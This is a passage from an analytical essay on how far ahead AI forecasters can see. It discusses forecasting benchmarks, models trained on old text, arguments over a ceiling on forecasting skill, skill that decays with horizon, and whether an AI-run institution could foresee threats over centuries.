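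Leaderboards can also reward gambling. Suppose a hundred questions all depend on one election that either side is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster answers 50% each time and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler picks a winner and answers every question as if that side were certain to win, which gives a perfect score of 0 half the time and the worst possible score of 1 otherwise. The gambler's average is 0.5, twice as bad, but if ten gamblers enter, at least one will probably come top.

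FutureEval avoids most of these problems because its questions are about the future and each stays open to bots for only an hour and a half, but this limits it to short horizons. The further back a backtest goes, the more years of news must be kept from the model, so leaks are most dangerous in long-range tests, where backtesting would save the most time.

### Forecasts of AI progress

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts about AI with what happened, and found that nearly every kind of forecaster had underestimated progress (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

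| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
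| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved problem of the rank of the Millennium Problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two rows were higher than most people's. He had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem like the one in the last row by the end of 2027.

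Not all the forecasts were too low. Most people expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks it would have worked well to assume that whatever they promised within six months would take six to eighteen.

AI forecasters underestimated AI progress, as people did. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) calls AI progress a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work in other fields seem to fail there. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year.

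Some experts told Alexander that there is no anomaly to explain. Their view has some merit, because these questions are as closely related as the AI questions in the 2022 persuasion tournament were, so one surprise can look like several. But bad luck becomes a weaker explanation each time this happens, and Alexander says it happens every year. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also greatly underestimated AI progress.

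Todd explains his own mistakes more specifically. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was sensible given what he knew, but the new trend continued and those forecasts were much too low.

An error in the growth rate also matters more when growth is fast. The 1980 forecast of world population used a growth rate about a tenth too high, which made little difference to the total after twenty-five years. If a quantity doubles every year, an error of a tenth in the doubling rate puts the forecast out by a factor of two after ten years. A forecaster of AI may therefore understand her subject as well as a demographer does and still be unable to forecast nearly as far ahead.

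Trusting steep trends can make long-range forecasts worse. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave language models the early part of a series that was growing faster and faster, and asked for a range of likely later values. The series included Covid cases, American house prices up to the end of 2005, and prices during episodes of hyperinflation. In each case the growth later ended. The more capable models made worse long-range forecasts because they recognised the trend and projected it forward more strongly.

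Their largest dataset covers measles in the United States from 1928 to 1962, with 1,339 outbreaks or quiet seasons in different states. The more capable models forecast better than the less capable ones two weeks ahead, but worse from about twelve weeks ahead, because they kept setting their highest estimates as if cases would keep rising.

Knowledge of the history didn't reliably help. Claude Opus 4.6's forecast of Brazilian prices in the late 1980s mentioned that a currency reform might end the inflation, but it still followed the trend, and its central estimate was about seven million times too high.

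So trusting the trend would have improved forecasts of AI but made forecasts of measles much worse, and expecting growth to slow would have had the opposite effect. During rapid change, forecasters most need to know when the change will stop, and they may not be able to tell from the data so far. Metaculus instructs its bots to remember that the world usually changes slowly, which is good advice for most questions but poor advice for questions about AI.

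### Models trained on old text

Researchers could test long-range forecasts without waiting for the outcomes by using language models trained only on old text, as suggested in the previous section. For example, they could ask a model trained only on text written before 1914 to forecast events in 1938, and grade its answers right away.

Several language models have now been trained only on text from before a cutoff date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one with a 1913 cutoff and mentions the Ranke-4B family, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024 and tests them on forecasts of stock returns. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) build a similar family and describe its accuracy as a conservative lower bound on what can be forecast without leaks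 of later information.

The bound is very conservative because the models are small and far weaker than the systems that match superforecasters. Those in *DatedGPT* have 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and the largest of the recent models with yearly cutoffs have 4 billion. If one of them failed to foresee the 1930s, that would be weak evidence about whether the 1930s were foreseeable. There may also be too little old text to train a much better model, and modern text can get into the training data. For example, a model trained on London publications from 1800 to 1875 sometimes writes "Digitized by Google".

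Researchers would also have to choose the right benchmark. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) asked models about past economic growth, giving them only a date. Models that couldn't have known the answer still reached an AUC of up to 0.64, apparently from general expectations about particular dates and periods. To show any skill, a forecaster from 1913 would need to beat that kind of guess, not just the 0.5 expected from chance.

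No one seems to have published scores yet for these models' forecasts decades ahead. Even good scores would need careful interpretation. If the 1913 model were asked a hundred questions about Europe in 1920, for example, the answers would mostly depend on one event, the First World War.

### Replaying a strategy game

Researchers can run a simulated world as many times as they like. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses Freeciv, a free computer game modelled on *Civilization* in which rival peoples found cities, develop technology and fight wars. The researchers stopped games at turn 60, gave language models a written report on the state of the world, and asked them to forecast its state at seven later points, from 30 to 210 turns ahead. A question might ask whether a people would have more than 25 cities by turn 240, or how much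 gold it would have. The rest of the game runs quickly, so the answers are available at once.

This gives the clearest curve yet of AI accuracy against horizon. For nine models, the average Brier score on yes/no questions was 0.205 at 30 turns, worsened to 0.287 at 150, and improved to 0.264 at 210. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the models' average at the longer horizons. The models made almost no mistakes on questions about turn 60 itself, so they had understood the reports. On questions that asked for a number, the average error was 4.8 times as large at 210 turns as at 30, though some of that may come from treasuries and empires growing during the game.

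Merrill and colleagues used the same game to compare stronger and weaker models. On numerical questions 30 turns ahead, the rank correlation between capability and accuracy was 0.67. (It would be 1 if accuracy always rose with capability, and −1 if it always fell.) At 210 turns the correlation was −0.42, so anyone who chose a forecaster by its short-range scores would have tended to pick a bad one for the long range.

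This did not show up at all on yes/no questions, where the more capable models still did better at 210 turns. Suppose a people has 300 gold at turn 60 and ends up with 400. One model's high estimate is 1,000 and another's is 50,000. If the question is whether the treasury will grow, both models forecast that it probably will and score well. Only a question about the amount shows how far off the second model was. FutureEval includes some numerical questions, but ForecastBench has used only yes/no questions so far and planned to add questions about ranges in autumn 2026.

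The models in both studies are older than the best ones of late 2026, and newer ones may not have the same fault. But models that reasoned for longer still had it, with a correlation of −0.56 at 210 turns.

Researchers can also run experiments in the game that they can't run on history. They load a saved game, change one thing, such as a people's form of government, and see what difference it makes. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.17 on ordinary questions and 0.36 when it had to forecast the effects of a switch to a republic. AI may have a similar weakness when forecasting real events. Alexander reports that in a test about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" Experts told him that AI probably still trailed the best superforecasters on such questions.

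Lee and colleagues also propose running the same saved game many times with different random events, much as Martin and colleagues did with posts on their simulated network. Researchers could then work out the best possible score at every horizon and see how much of a model's error was avoidable.

The answer would hold for the game, whose peoples are simple programs that follow fixed rules. Models that forecast the game well also tend to do well on ForecastBench, but the correlation is only 0.43. So far only ten volunteers have tried the questions, and only 24 of the numerical ones. Their combined forecasts were about as good as spreading the probability evenly over all the possible answers.

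## Would a forecaster far better than humans see much further ahead?

AI forecasters have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters at short horizons, and people who follow the field disagree about how much more accurate AI can become. Some think even the best possible forecaster would do only slightly better than people already do, while others expect machines to do far better. Most of this dispute is about accuracy at short horizons, where a forecaster could improve a great deal without seeing much further ahead.

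### The case for a low ceiling

Daniel Reeves, who helped write the study that found betting markets only slightly better than simple models, expects AI to become only slightly better than people at forecasting. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (July 2026), he compares most of the predictions people care about with predicting next month's weather. He also gives the example of a game between two top sports teams, which is roughly a coin flip. Accounting for home advantage improves the forecast a little, and reading the star players' social media posts might improve it a tiny bit more, but he doubts that even a superintelligence could do much better than a simple rule that gives the favourite a 60% chance. In a footnote, he limits his claim to the next couple of years and says it may not hold for an actual superintelligence.

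Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made a similar prediction in 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They think there are few real-world mental tasks at which AI can far outperform people, as it does in chess. At many tasks, they argue, chance limits how well anyone can do, and people are already near that limit. Their two examples are forecasting and persuasion. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if those people work in teams and have simple automated tools.

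Reeves agrees with them about forecasting but rejects the broader lesson. He expects AI to become wildly better than people at most things, so he thinks forecasting is a bad test of how powerful AI will be. He compares it to testing an AI on Candy Land, a children's board game decided entirely by luck.

A third argument for a low ceiling comes from chaos. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, consider a mind with unlimited computing power that still obeys the laws of physics. Such a mind could have little advantage over people at a task, either because the task is so easy that people already do it perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or because it is so hard that nobody can do it well.

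Pinball is an example of a hard forecasting task. Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the table's round bumpers. At that rate, a player who knew the position to within a millimetre could follow the ball for about two bounces. Knowing it to within the width of an atom, which is ten million times more precise, would extend this to only about 12 bounces, after which the uncertainty would be as large as a bumper.

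*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that this kind of argument would also rule out successful human planning. People live among chaotic systems too, and they still make plans that work. To show that a superintelligence would do no better, someone would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularity there is, which nobody has done. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* adds that a clever planner would choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable events.

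I think the reply succeeds against any general claim that people are near the limit. But it gives no reason to think the limit is far away, and for some systems, such as pinball, the limit is close.

### Alexander's estimate of the room above people

Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters and a 30% chance that it will level off near them. As part of his reply to Reeves, he compares how much different forecasters improve on the Brier score they would get by always saying 50%. The betting markets in Reeves's sports data improved it by 0.04, while Metaculus's professional forecasters, whose questions are mostly geopolitical, improve it by 0.13. The professionals have therefore already removed about three times as much error as the sports results would suggest was possible.

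That is a good reason not to apply a limit from sport to geopolitics, but it doesn't show how much of the professionals' remaining score, about 0.12, is avoidable error. It could be nearly all of it or almost none.

Alexander tries to estimate the remainder by analogy, using a scale based on Metaculus scores. On this scale, always saying 50% scores −20, an average person 0, the best AI forecasters 30, the professionals 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. Some of these figures are guesses. He then considers three earlier advances and asks what AI would score if it improved on the best people by as much.

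The first is the improvement from simple statistical models to betting markets in Reeves's data. The second is the gap between the professionals and Samotsvety, a team of especially successful forecasters. Samotsvety's published record suggests a score of about 50, which is 15 points above the professionals. If AI beat Samotsvety by another 15 points, it would score 65.

The third comes from chess. When computers first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap would have been enough to give people the advantage again. The best programs can now give up the equivalent of about 2.4 pawns, which Alexander rounds up to three. Three pawns is about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster, so he adds about three times the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals.

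To show what the scores would mean, he imagines a prediction market at 50% on an event that will happen, and estimates the average probability that each AI would give. I calculated the last column of the table from his figures, assuming that the AI is calibrated and that half of the events the market puts at 50% happen.

| AI improves on the best people by as much as | Score | AI's average forecast when the event happens | Skill over the market |
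|---|---|---|---|
| Betting markets improved on a simple model | 56 | 54% | 8% |
| Samotsvety improved on the professionals | 65 | 56% | 12% |
| Chess programs improved on the best players | 85 | 62% | 24% |

A forecaster's probabilities can vary widely between questions even if she gives the actual outcomes an average probability of only 54%. If the market said 50% on every question, a calibrated forecaster could reach that average by saying 64% on half of them and 36% on the rest. To average 62%, she would have to say about 75% and 25%.

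The second and third estimates depend heavily on Samotsvety's score. Alexander calls the team's record page something of an advertisement, and one of his reviewers thought 40 was more realistic than 50. A score of 40 would cut Samotsvety's lead over the professionals from 15 points to 5. The second estimate would then fall from 65 to 45 and the third from 85 to around 50 or 55, both lower than the estimate from Reeves's data.

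A deeper problem with comparing forecasting to chess is that the choice of game assumes much of the answer. Chess has no dice or hidden pieces, so players could in principle avoid every mistake, while Candy Land, Reeves's comparison, has no avoidable mistakes. Forecasting is somewhere in between. Alexander presents his figures as rough anchors and says the true gain could be totally different if AI turns out much better or worse than past technologies.

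### What the 2026 results have tested

Some earlier predictions of how soon AI would match human forecasters can now be graded. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* Cowen was right about the kinds of questions that the tests use. Metaculus's forecasters also slightly underestimated AI's progress. In July 2026, Alexander reported that they gave a 15% chance that a bot would win that summer's Metaculus Cup, and one did.

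AI could match human forecasters and still be unable to do much better. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't *meaningfully outperform* trained people, and Reeves allows for a slight lead. Metaculus's contest between teams of bots and professionals comes closest to the comparison they had in mind. It produced near-ties in spring and summer 2026, and Wilson found no significant change between the two. These results are consistent with a plateau at the human level, but two seasons with wide margins of error can't rule out continued improvement.

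Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human faults such as poor calibration. If AI wins only because it is better calibrated, they could reasonably say they had already allowed for that small advantage. Others could reply that poor calibration is a real and harmful error.

Access to market prices makes the results harder to interpret. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had been given. Forecasters who all start from the same price will get similar scores even if a much better forecast is possible, so similar scores on those questions are weak evidence of a ceiling on accuracy.

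In the forecasts of AI progress that Todd graded, AI experts did better than superforecasters, so the best general forecasters were making avoidable errors on at least one important subject. This is evidence against a limit on accuracy near the level of superforecasters. But Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about geopolitics, where experts have no comparable record of beating superforecasters.

The dispute about short horizons may be settled soon. In July 2026 Alexander estimated that AI was gaining 0.9 points a month on his scale. If the best AI forecasters started at 30 that summer and kept improving at that rate, they would pass the professionals' score of 35 within about six months. They would reach 56 around the start of 2029, 65 late that year and 85 in 2031. Alexander expects to have a good idea of who is right by mid-2027 and a decisive answer a year later.

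But these contests cover months, so even a decisive answer would not show how well forecasters do over years. Alexander wrote in November 2026 that forecasters still need to learn how AI's success falls off on less traditional questions.

### Does more intelligence help less further ahead?

Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022) that extra intelligence helps less at long horizons. As forecasters look further ahead, the best possible forecast gets less accurate and takes more skill and data to make. At some point the system becomes unpredictable, as the weather does, and a simple rule such as the long-run average does as well as any other method. They conclude that extra ability is most useful at intermediate horizons, and cite Tetlock's advice that forecasters skip questions that are too easy or hopeless.

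Barak and Edelman apply this to companies by imagining a contest between a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and a firm run entirely by AI. An AI engineer could be far better than a human one, because people can check a bridge design or a piece of software on its own merits. But a ten-year strategy depends on what competitors, customers and governments will do, so they expect an AI chief executive to have a much smaller advantage, if any.

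Their other evidence comes from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average on the cognitive part, compared with 0.85 for heads of large companies, 0.7 for members of parliament and 0.6 for mayors. Yet the heads of large companies earned three times as much as the doctors. They argue that if fast information processing were the key to leading a company, companies would choose leaders from the top 0.1%.

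I don't find this convincing as evidence about forecasting. Companies and voters may choose leaders for their charm, connections or stamina, and nobody measured whether the higher scorers made better long-range predictions. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) makes a similar point about charisma, and adds that finding the right simple rule can be difficult. It concludes that Barak and Edelman showed that a superintelligence's advantage may be smaller than people expect, but not that it is close to zero. People are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable.

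### Sharper forecasts and slower decay

A better forecaster could have more skill at a given horizon, or her skill could fall more slowly as the horizon grows. These two improvements have very different effects on how far ahead she can see.

Here is an invented illustration. A forecaster's skill over the base rate is 0.5 for events that are about to happen, and each extra year of horizon multiplies it by 0.81. Her skill h years ahead is therefore 0.5 × 0.81ʰ. Suppose a planner considers her forecasts useful until their skill falls to 0.1. That happens after

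ln(0.5 / 0.1) / −ln(0.81) = 7.6 years

The table compares her with three better forecasters.

| Forecaster | Skill at the start | Yearly multiplier | Skill at 1 year | At 5 years | At 10 years | At 25 years | Falls to 0.1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.06 | Under 0.01 | 7.6 years |
| Sharper | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.11 | Under 0.01 | 10.4 years |
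| Slower decay | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 31 years |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 43 years |

Slowing the decay adds more than twenty years to the time skill takes to fall to 0.1, while raising the starting skill from 0.5 to 0.9 adds less than three. Even a perfect starting skill of 1 would add little more, since it would still fall to 0.1 after 10.9 years if the decay were not slowed.

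Anyone who used a short tournament to choose a forecaster for long-range work would pick the wrong one. One year ahead, the sharper forecaster beats the one whose accuracy decays more slowly, by 0.73 to 0.48, but the order reverses after 3.7 years.

Barak and Edelman's argument fits the sharper forecaster well, since her lead over the original shrinks from 0.4 at the start to about 0.05 at ten years. But the lead of the forecaster with slower decay grows from zero to a peak of 0.24 at about nine years. If AI improved in that way, its advantage would be greatest on the kind of ten-year strategy for which Barak and Edelman expect it to be small.

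However, a forecaster may not be able to slow the decay just by being clever. The multiplier of 0.81 comes from the imaginary country that has a 5% chance each year of switching, without warning, between democracy and dictatorship. In that example, the multiplier depends only on the country's chance of switching, so it is the same for every forecaster.

To raise the multiplier to 0.95, she would have to foresee three out of every four switches, however far ahead they were. The switches she missed would then occur at 1.25% a year instead of 5%. If she instead had two years' warning of every switch, her horizon would grow by only two years, as in the earlier example of the split in the army.

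### What could slow the decay

A better causal model could help forecasters see much further ahead where the main problem is a wrong trend or rate. For example, Farmer and Lafond's formula for technology costs implies that, with twenty years of data, knowing the true trend would remove about 5% of the expected squared error one year ahead, 33% at ten years and 56% at twenty-five. In this case, contrary to Barak and Edelman's general claim, better understanding helps more at longer horizons. The rest of the error comes from future shocks.

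Alexander suggests that some social questions may be like this, such as whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. A genius who really understood AI and economics could judge whether current methods will keep improving and whether cheap AI labour would replace workers or make them more useful. He thinks such a person might face almost no irreducible uncertainty. That seems too optimistic to me, because governments might ban or subsidise AI labour, and the people who will make those decisions in the 2040s don't yet know what they will decide.

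A little evidence suggests that technology is easier than politics in this respect. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo. The essay's technical forecasts mostly held up, including the rise of chatbots and AI agents and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. Its forecasts about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly did not. This is a single essay, and it is well known partly because so much of it came true, so it is weak evidence about how well such forecasts usually do.

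Far more observation would reduce uncertainty about the present, but in a chaotic system such as pinball the returns diminish quickly. It could help much more with slow processes that nobody currently measures. Sensors in a city's water mains, for example, might reveal which pipes are likely to fail over the next twenty years. But sensors can't detect a drought that hasn't begun or an invention that nobody has made.

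A forecaster with access to private information could learn of plans and facts that people conceal, such as secret loans or a hidden weapons programme. An AI that could read a government's files might know years ahead that the government intended to test a bomb. It could see about as far ahead as the government had planned, and less far if the government changed its mind.

Even complete access to a person's brain might not reveal what that person will decide years later. AI Impacts estimates that where networks of neurons behave chaotically, small differences in their activity typically grow large in less than a second. An exact copy of a brain would therefore soon stop matching the original. People are often predictable anyway, because some brain activity isn't chaotic and some chaotic activity has stable averages. A forecaster might know that a minister usually backs down under pressure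 without knowing what she will do in a particular crisis in 2040.

Simulation could remove errors of calculation. A forecaster could run a model of a society thousands of times and count how often each outcome occurred, which might give much better odds for events with no past cases. The runs would also show which facts the outcome depends on, and so where better data would help. But the forecaster still couldn't tell which run the real world will follow, and the odds are only as accurate as the model's rules, as Laskar's simulations of Mercury without Einstein's corrections showed.

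The odds may also change in ways that nobody can predict. Heninger and Johnson note that some chaotic systems have stable statistics, so a forecaster can describe their typical behaviour at any point in the future. In others, the statistics also change chaotically, and simulation would eventually fail to predict even those. A society may be like the second kind if its institutions keep changing.

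Some critics of the chaos argument propose controlling a chaotic system instead of forecasting it. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* uses the example of a double pendulum, one rod hanging from another, which swings chaotically when left alone but stays upright and predictable if vibrated fast enough. A commenter on *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* says more generally that the better someone can control outcomes, the less they need accurate long-range forecasts. For example, a pinball player doesn't have to predict the twelfth bounce if she can hit the ball again after the second.

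Intervening would let a powerful forecaster be confident about more outcomes, but only ones she could keep correcting. AI Impacts says controlling the weather would require new adjustments every day, because the uncertainty would keep growing. If the corrections stopped, the outcome would become unpredictable again.

### Why a year of results can't settle it

AI developers could try to measure how a forecaster's skill decays over one year and extend the curve, but curves that match for the first year can differ greatly later. The table shows three invented curves for a forecaster's skill h years ahead.

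| How skill falls | Formula | At 6 months | At 1 year | At 10 years | Falls to 0.1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a straight line to zero | 0.5 − 0.095h | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0 | 4.2 years |
| By 19% a year | 0.5 × 0.81ʰ | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 7.6 years |
| Partly fast, partly slow | 0.3 × 0.7ʰ + 0.2 × 0.98ʰ | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 34 years |

The curves stay within 0.004 of one another for the first year, so a tournament would need an enormous number of unrelated questions to tell them apart. But one forecaster's predictions stop being useful after four years, and another's after 34.

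The third curve is quite plausible. Some of a forecaster's skill may come from following the news, which soon goes out of date, and some from understanding slow trends such as ageing populations. Losing the advantage from news would account for most of the change in the first year, and the skill left after ten years would come from understanding slow trends. Longer tests on separate subjects would help, but a new AI will be obsolete long before a twenty-year test of it ends.

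Forecasters can agree on a long-range forecast and still be wrong. In July 2026 Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. One said 7% and the other 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. All three could share a mistake, and nobody can grade them until 2040. The same two systems gave a 1–2% chance to a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI. Alexander didn't accept that estimate, because he thought the question was probably unlike the ones on which such systems had proved themselves.

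### What small gains are worth

Even if Reeves is right and AI improves on people only slightly, that could still be very useful to anyone who makes many decisions. Alexander says he usually knows roughly how likely an event is before he checks a prediction market, and wants to find out whether it is closer to 55% or 75%, a level of detail at which a few percentage points matter. He adds that a better forecaster might also notice risks nobody had thought to ask about, such as a new kind of pandemic, an ability that a score on existing questions wouldn't measure.

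Suppose a government faces a hundred separate threats, each with a 50% chance of causing a loss of 100 million, and can prevent each one for 60 million. With no better information, it should prevent none and expect to lose 5,000 million. The forecaster from Alexander's lowest estimate assigns a 64% chance to half of the threats and 36% to the other half. If the government prevents only the likelier half, its expected cost falls to 4,800 million. With the forecaster from his highest estimate, who assigns 75% and 25%, the cost falls to 4,250 million. But if preventing each threat cost 70 million, the first forecaster would change no decisions and save nothing, while the second would still save 250 million.

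## How far ahead could an institution run by AI reliably see?

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could keep an institution and its goals in place almost indefinitely, and the philosopher William MacAskill builds on their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Such an AI-run institution might last far longer than the horizon of any political forecast that anyone has graded.

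MacAskill imagines a government that dominates the world and wants to make its constitution permanent. It trains an AI whose goal is to enforce the constitution, and makes every military and police robot obey the AI. It stores copies of the AI in several places so a single disaster can't destroy them all. Later versions may drift as they learn, so the government reloads the original from time to time to check them. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

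### How much foresight the argument needs

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill predicts that advanced AI will forecast further ahead. He expects leaders to make fewer of the mistakes that cost them power as a result, and thinks society could predict and manage almost any environmental danger. He also expects new technology to stop causing upheavals at "technological maturity", when people have discovered essentially everything they can.

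Storing and checking copies of the AI requires none of this. If a flood destroys one data centre, the order can restore the AI from another without having predicted the flood. MacAskill's example of the American founders also suggests that values can last without much foresight. Theirs have survived for about 250 years in a modified but recognisable form, though the founders foresaw neither railways nor nuclear weapons. (It is a favourable example, since many other constitutions have failed.)

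But an AI could stay perfectly loyal to its constitution and still lose control of the country to a rival. To stay in power, the institution has to foresee each danger or cope with it when it arrives. Its founders also have to write rules for situations they can't imagine, and even an AI that remembers exactly what they meant can't report their view on a question they never considered.

Technological maturity may come too late to help the order survive its hardest period. MacAskill assumes that AI will lead society to develop many new technologies within years or decades. During that time, before maturity is reached, inventions would arrive faster than ever and be especially hard to forecast.

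### Horizons by subject

The table lists what an institution like this would want to know. The measured entries come from the graded forecasts, cost records and orbital simulations in earlier sections, and the judgments are rough estimates based on the same evidence. The horizons show how far ahead forecasts seem to have some useful skill, which is a much lower standard than being accurate enough to rely on.

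| Subject | Horizon the evidence supports | What limits it | Would better forecasting help? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planets' orbits | About 50 million years | Small errors grow about tenfold every 10 million years | A little: ten times better measurements add about 10 million years | Measured, in simulations |
| Climate averages | Several decades, for a given path of emissions | Nobody knows how much people will emit | Yes for the physics, less for emissions | Judgment |
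| World population | 25 years, to within about 4% | Future birth rates | Somewhat, through better estimates of growth | Measured, but from one forecast |
| Cost of a technology that is already getting cheaper | Up to 20 years, within a wide range | Yearly shocks add up, and the estimated trend may be wrong | Yes, by finding the true trend | Measured |
| National borders | 25 years, with about an eighth less error than the base rate | Wars and secessions that nobody has planned yet | Unclear: specialists did no better than others | Measured, on 40 cases |
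| A particular war | A year or two | Secret plans, and decisions nobody has made yet | Yes, about as far ahead as the plans go | Judgment |
| A particular invention | A few years | Nobody can describe an idea before having it | Yes for work already under way, hardly at all for new ideas | Judgment |

The last two rows are the least certain. Superforecasters kept their skill for about a year on political questions in general, but nobody has tested them on enough wars to give a separate figure. The evidence on inventions conflicts. Forecasters badly misjudged AI progress less than two years ahead, yet army scientists using lenient grading rules gave fairly high marks to military forecasts made 20 to 30 years ahead.

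The events most likely to destroy an institution are among those with the shortest forecast horizons. An institution that could survive a bad forecast of solar panel prices might not survive a surprise attack with a weapon it didn't know about.

Even if an AI were extremely good at forecasting this year's questions, most of the horizons in the table might barely change, because better forecasts add only a few years if skill still decays at the same rate as before.

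No row about human affairs goes beyond 25 years, because hardly anyone has graded longer forecasts. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad says he knows of no studies of how well people forecast centuries ahead, except in a few narrow scientific fields. He adds that economists and risk analysts mostly refuse to make such forecasts, citing a lack of data and suitable theories.

Thorstad, a philosopher, also points out that predicting one number is easier than predicting whether a policy will do good overall. A charity can estimate how many malaria deaths its bed nets will prevent. But the nets also affect population, economic growth and government spending on health, and whether they do good overall depends on those effects too. An institution that made policy for centuries would have to predict the overall effect of every policy.

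### Why survival is harder than a good score

A forecaster can miss some questions and still have an excellent average score. An institution that has to survive can't average its results in this way, because one fatal surprise ends it. Small yearly risks therefore matter a great deal over long periods. If the chance of a fatal surprise is r each year, regardless of what happened before, the chance of at least one in n years is

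1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

| Yearly risk | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.99% | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

To have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, an institution would need a yearly risk of failure of about 1 in 9,500 from all dangers combined. Ten unrelated dangers that each carry a 0.1% yearly risk add up to about 1% a year, and removing nine of them would still leave a 63% chance of failure within a thousand years.

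Suppose a deadly threat appears once every ten years, and the order's AI has a 99% chance of recognising each one in time. That accuracy would be extraordinary in a forecasting tournament. But over a thousand years the AI would face a hundred threats, and its chance of recognising all of them in time would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

The AI also can't forecast a threat that nobody has thought of. Tarsney notes in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that most of the threats to humanity's survival that worry people now were unimaginable a hundred years ago. A committee in the 1920s could have given perfectly calibrated probabilities for every danger it listed and still missed engineered viruses.

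Asteroid tracking shows what foresight can achieve when people know what to look for. According to Thorstad, an asteroid more than a kilometre across hits the Earth about once in 600,000 years. Since the 1990s, American surveys costing $70 million have found about 95% of the nearby asteroids of that size. If the remaining 5% are no more likely to hit the Earth than the rest, an untracked one should hit only about once in 12 million years.

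Yet in 2019 a smaller asteroid, 100 metres across, passed within a fifth of the Moon's distance, and astronomers had detected it only the day before. They couldn't use the laws of motion to predict its path until they had seen it. Few other threats follow such well-known laws, and an enemy, unlike an asteroid, would try to avoid detection.

### Planning again and again

An institution can revise its plans as it goes, so it doesn't have to foresee a thousand years at once. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill calls a version of this "lock-in escape velocity". His example is a world government whose leaders are very likely to stay in power for ten years. They use that time to secure their power for the next twenty years, then use those twenty to secure the next forty, and so on.

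This shortens the forecasts the leaders need at the start, but the risk still compounds. Suppose an order has a 5% risk of losing power in its first ten years. In MacAskill's example, each period is twice as long as the one before, so seven periods add up to 1,270 years. The table compares this order with one that has to secure itself again every ten years.

| How the order renews its power | Chance of lasting 1,270 years |
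|---|---|
| Every 10 years, with a 5% risk each time | 0.15% |
| Each period twice as long, with a 5% risk in each | 70% |
| Each period twice as long, with half the previous risk | 90% |

The first row shows that frequent planning does little good by itself. In the second row, the risk per year has to halve with every period, so by the seventh it is 64 times lower than at the start. Only in the third row would the order be likely to last forever, because its chance of surviving stays at about 90% however many periods follow. The important assumption is therefore that every period of power makes the next one much safer. That might be true of rebellions if the leaders keep improving their control of the army, but it is harder to see why it would be true of a new disease unless they also used the time to improve medicine.

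### Warning time

Between plans, the order could watch for early signs of trouble and react quickly. It would then need only enough warning to act, which may be far less than the time it hopes to survive. Similarly, the pinball player in the previous section could keep hitting the ball instead of predicting every bounce.

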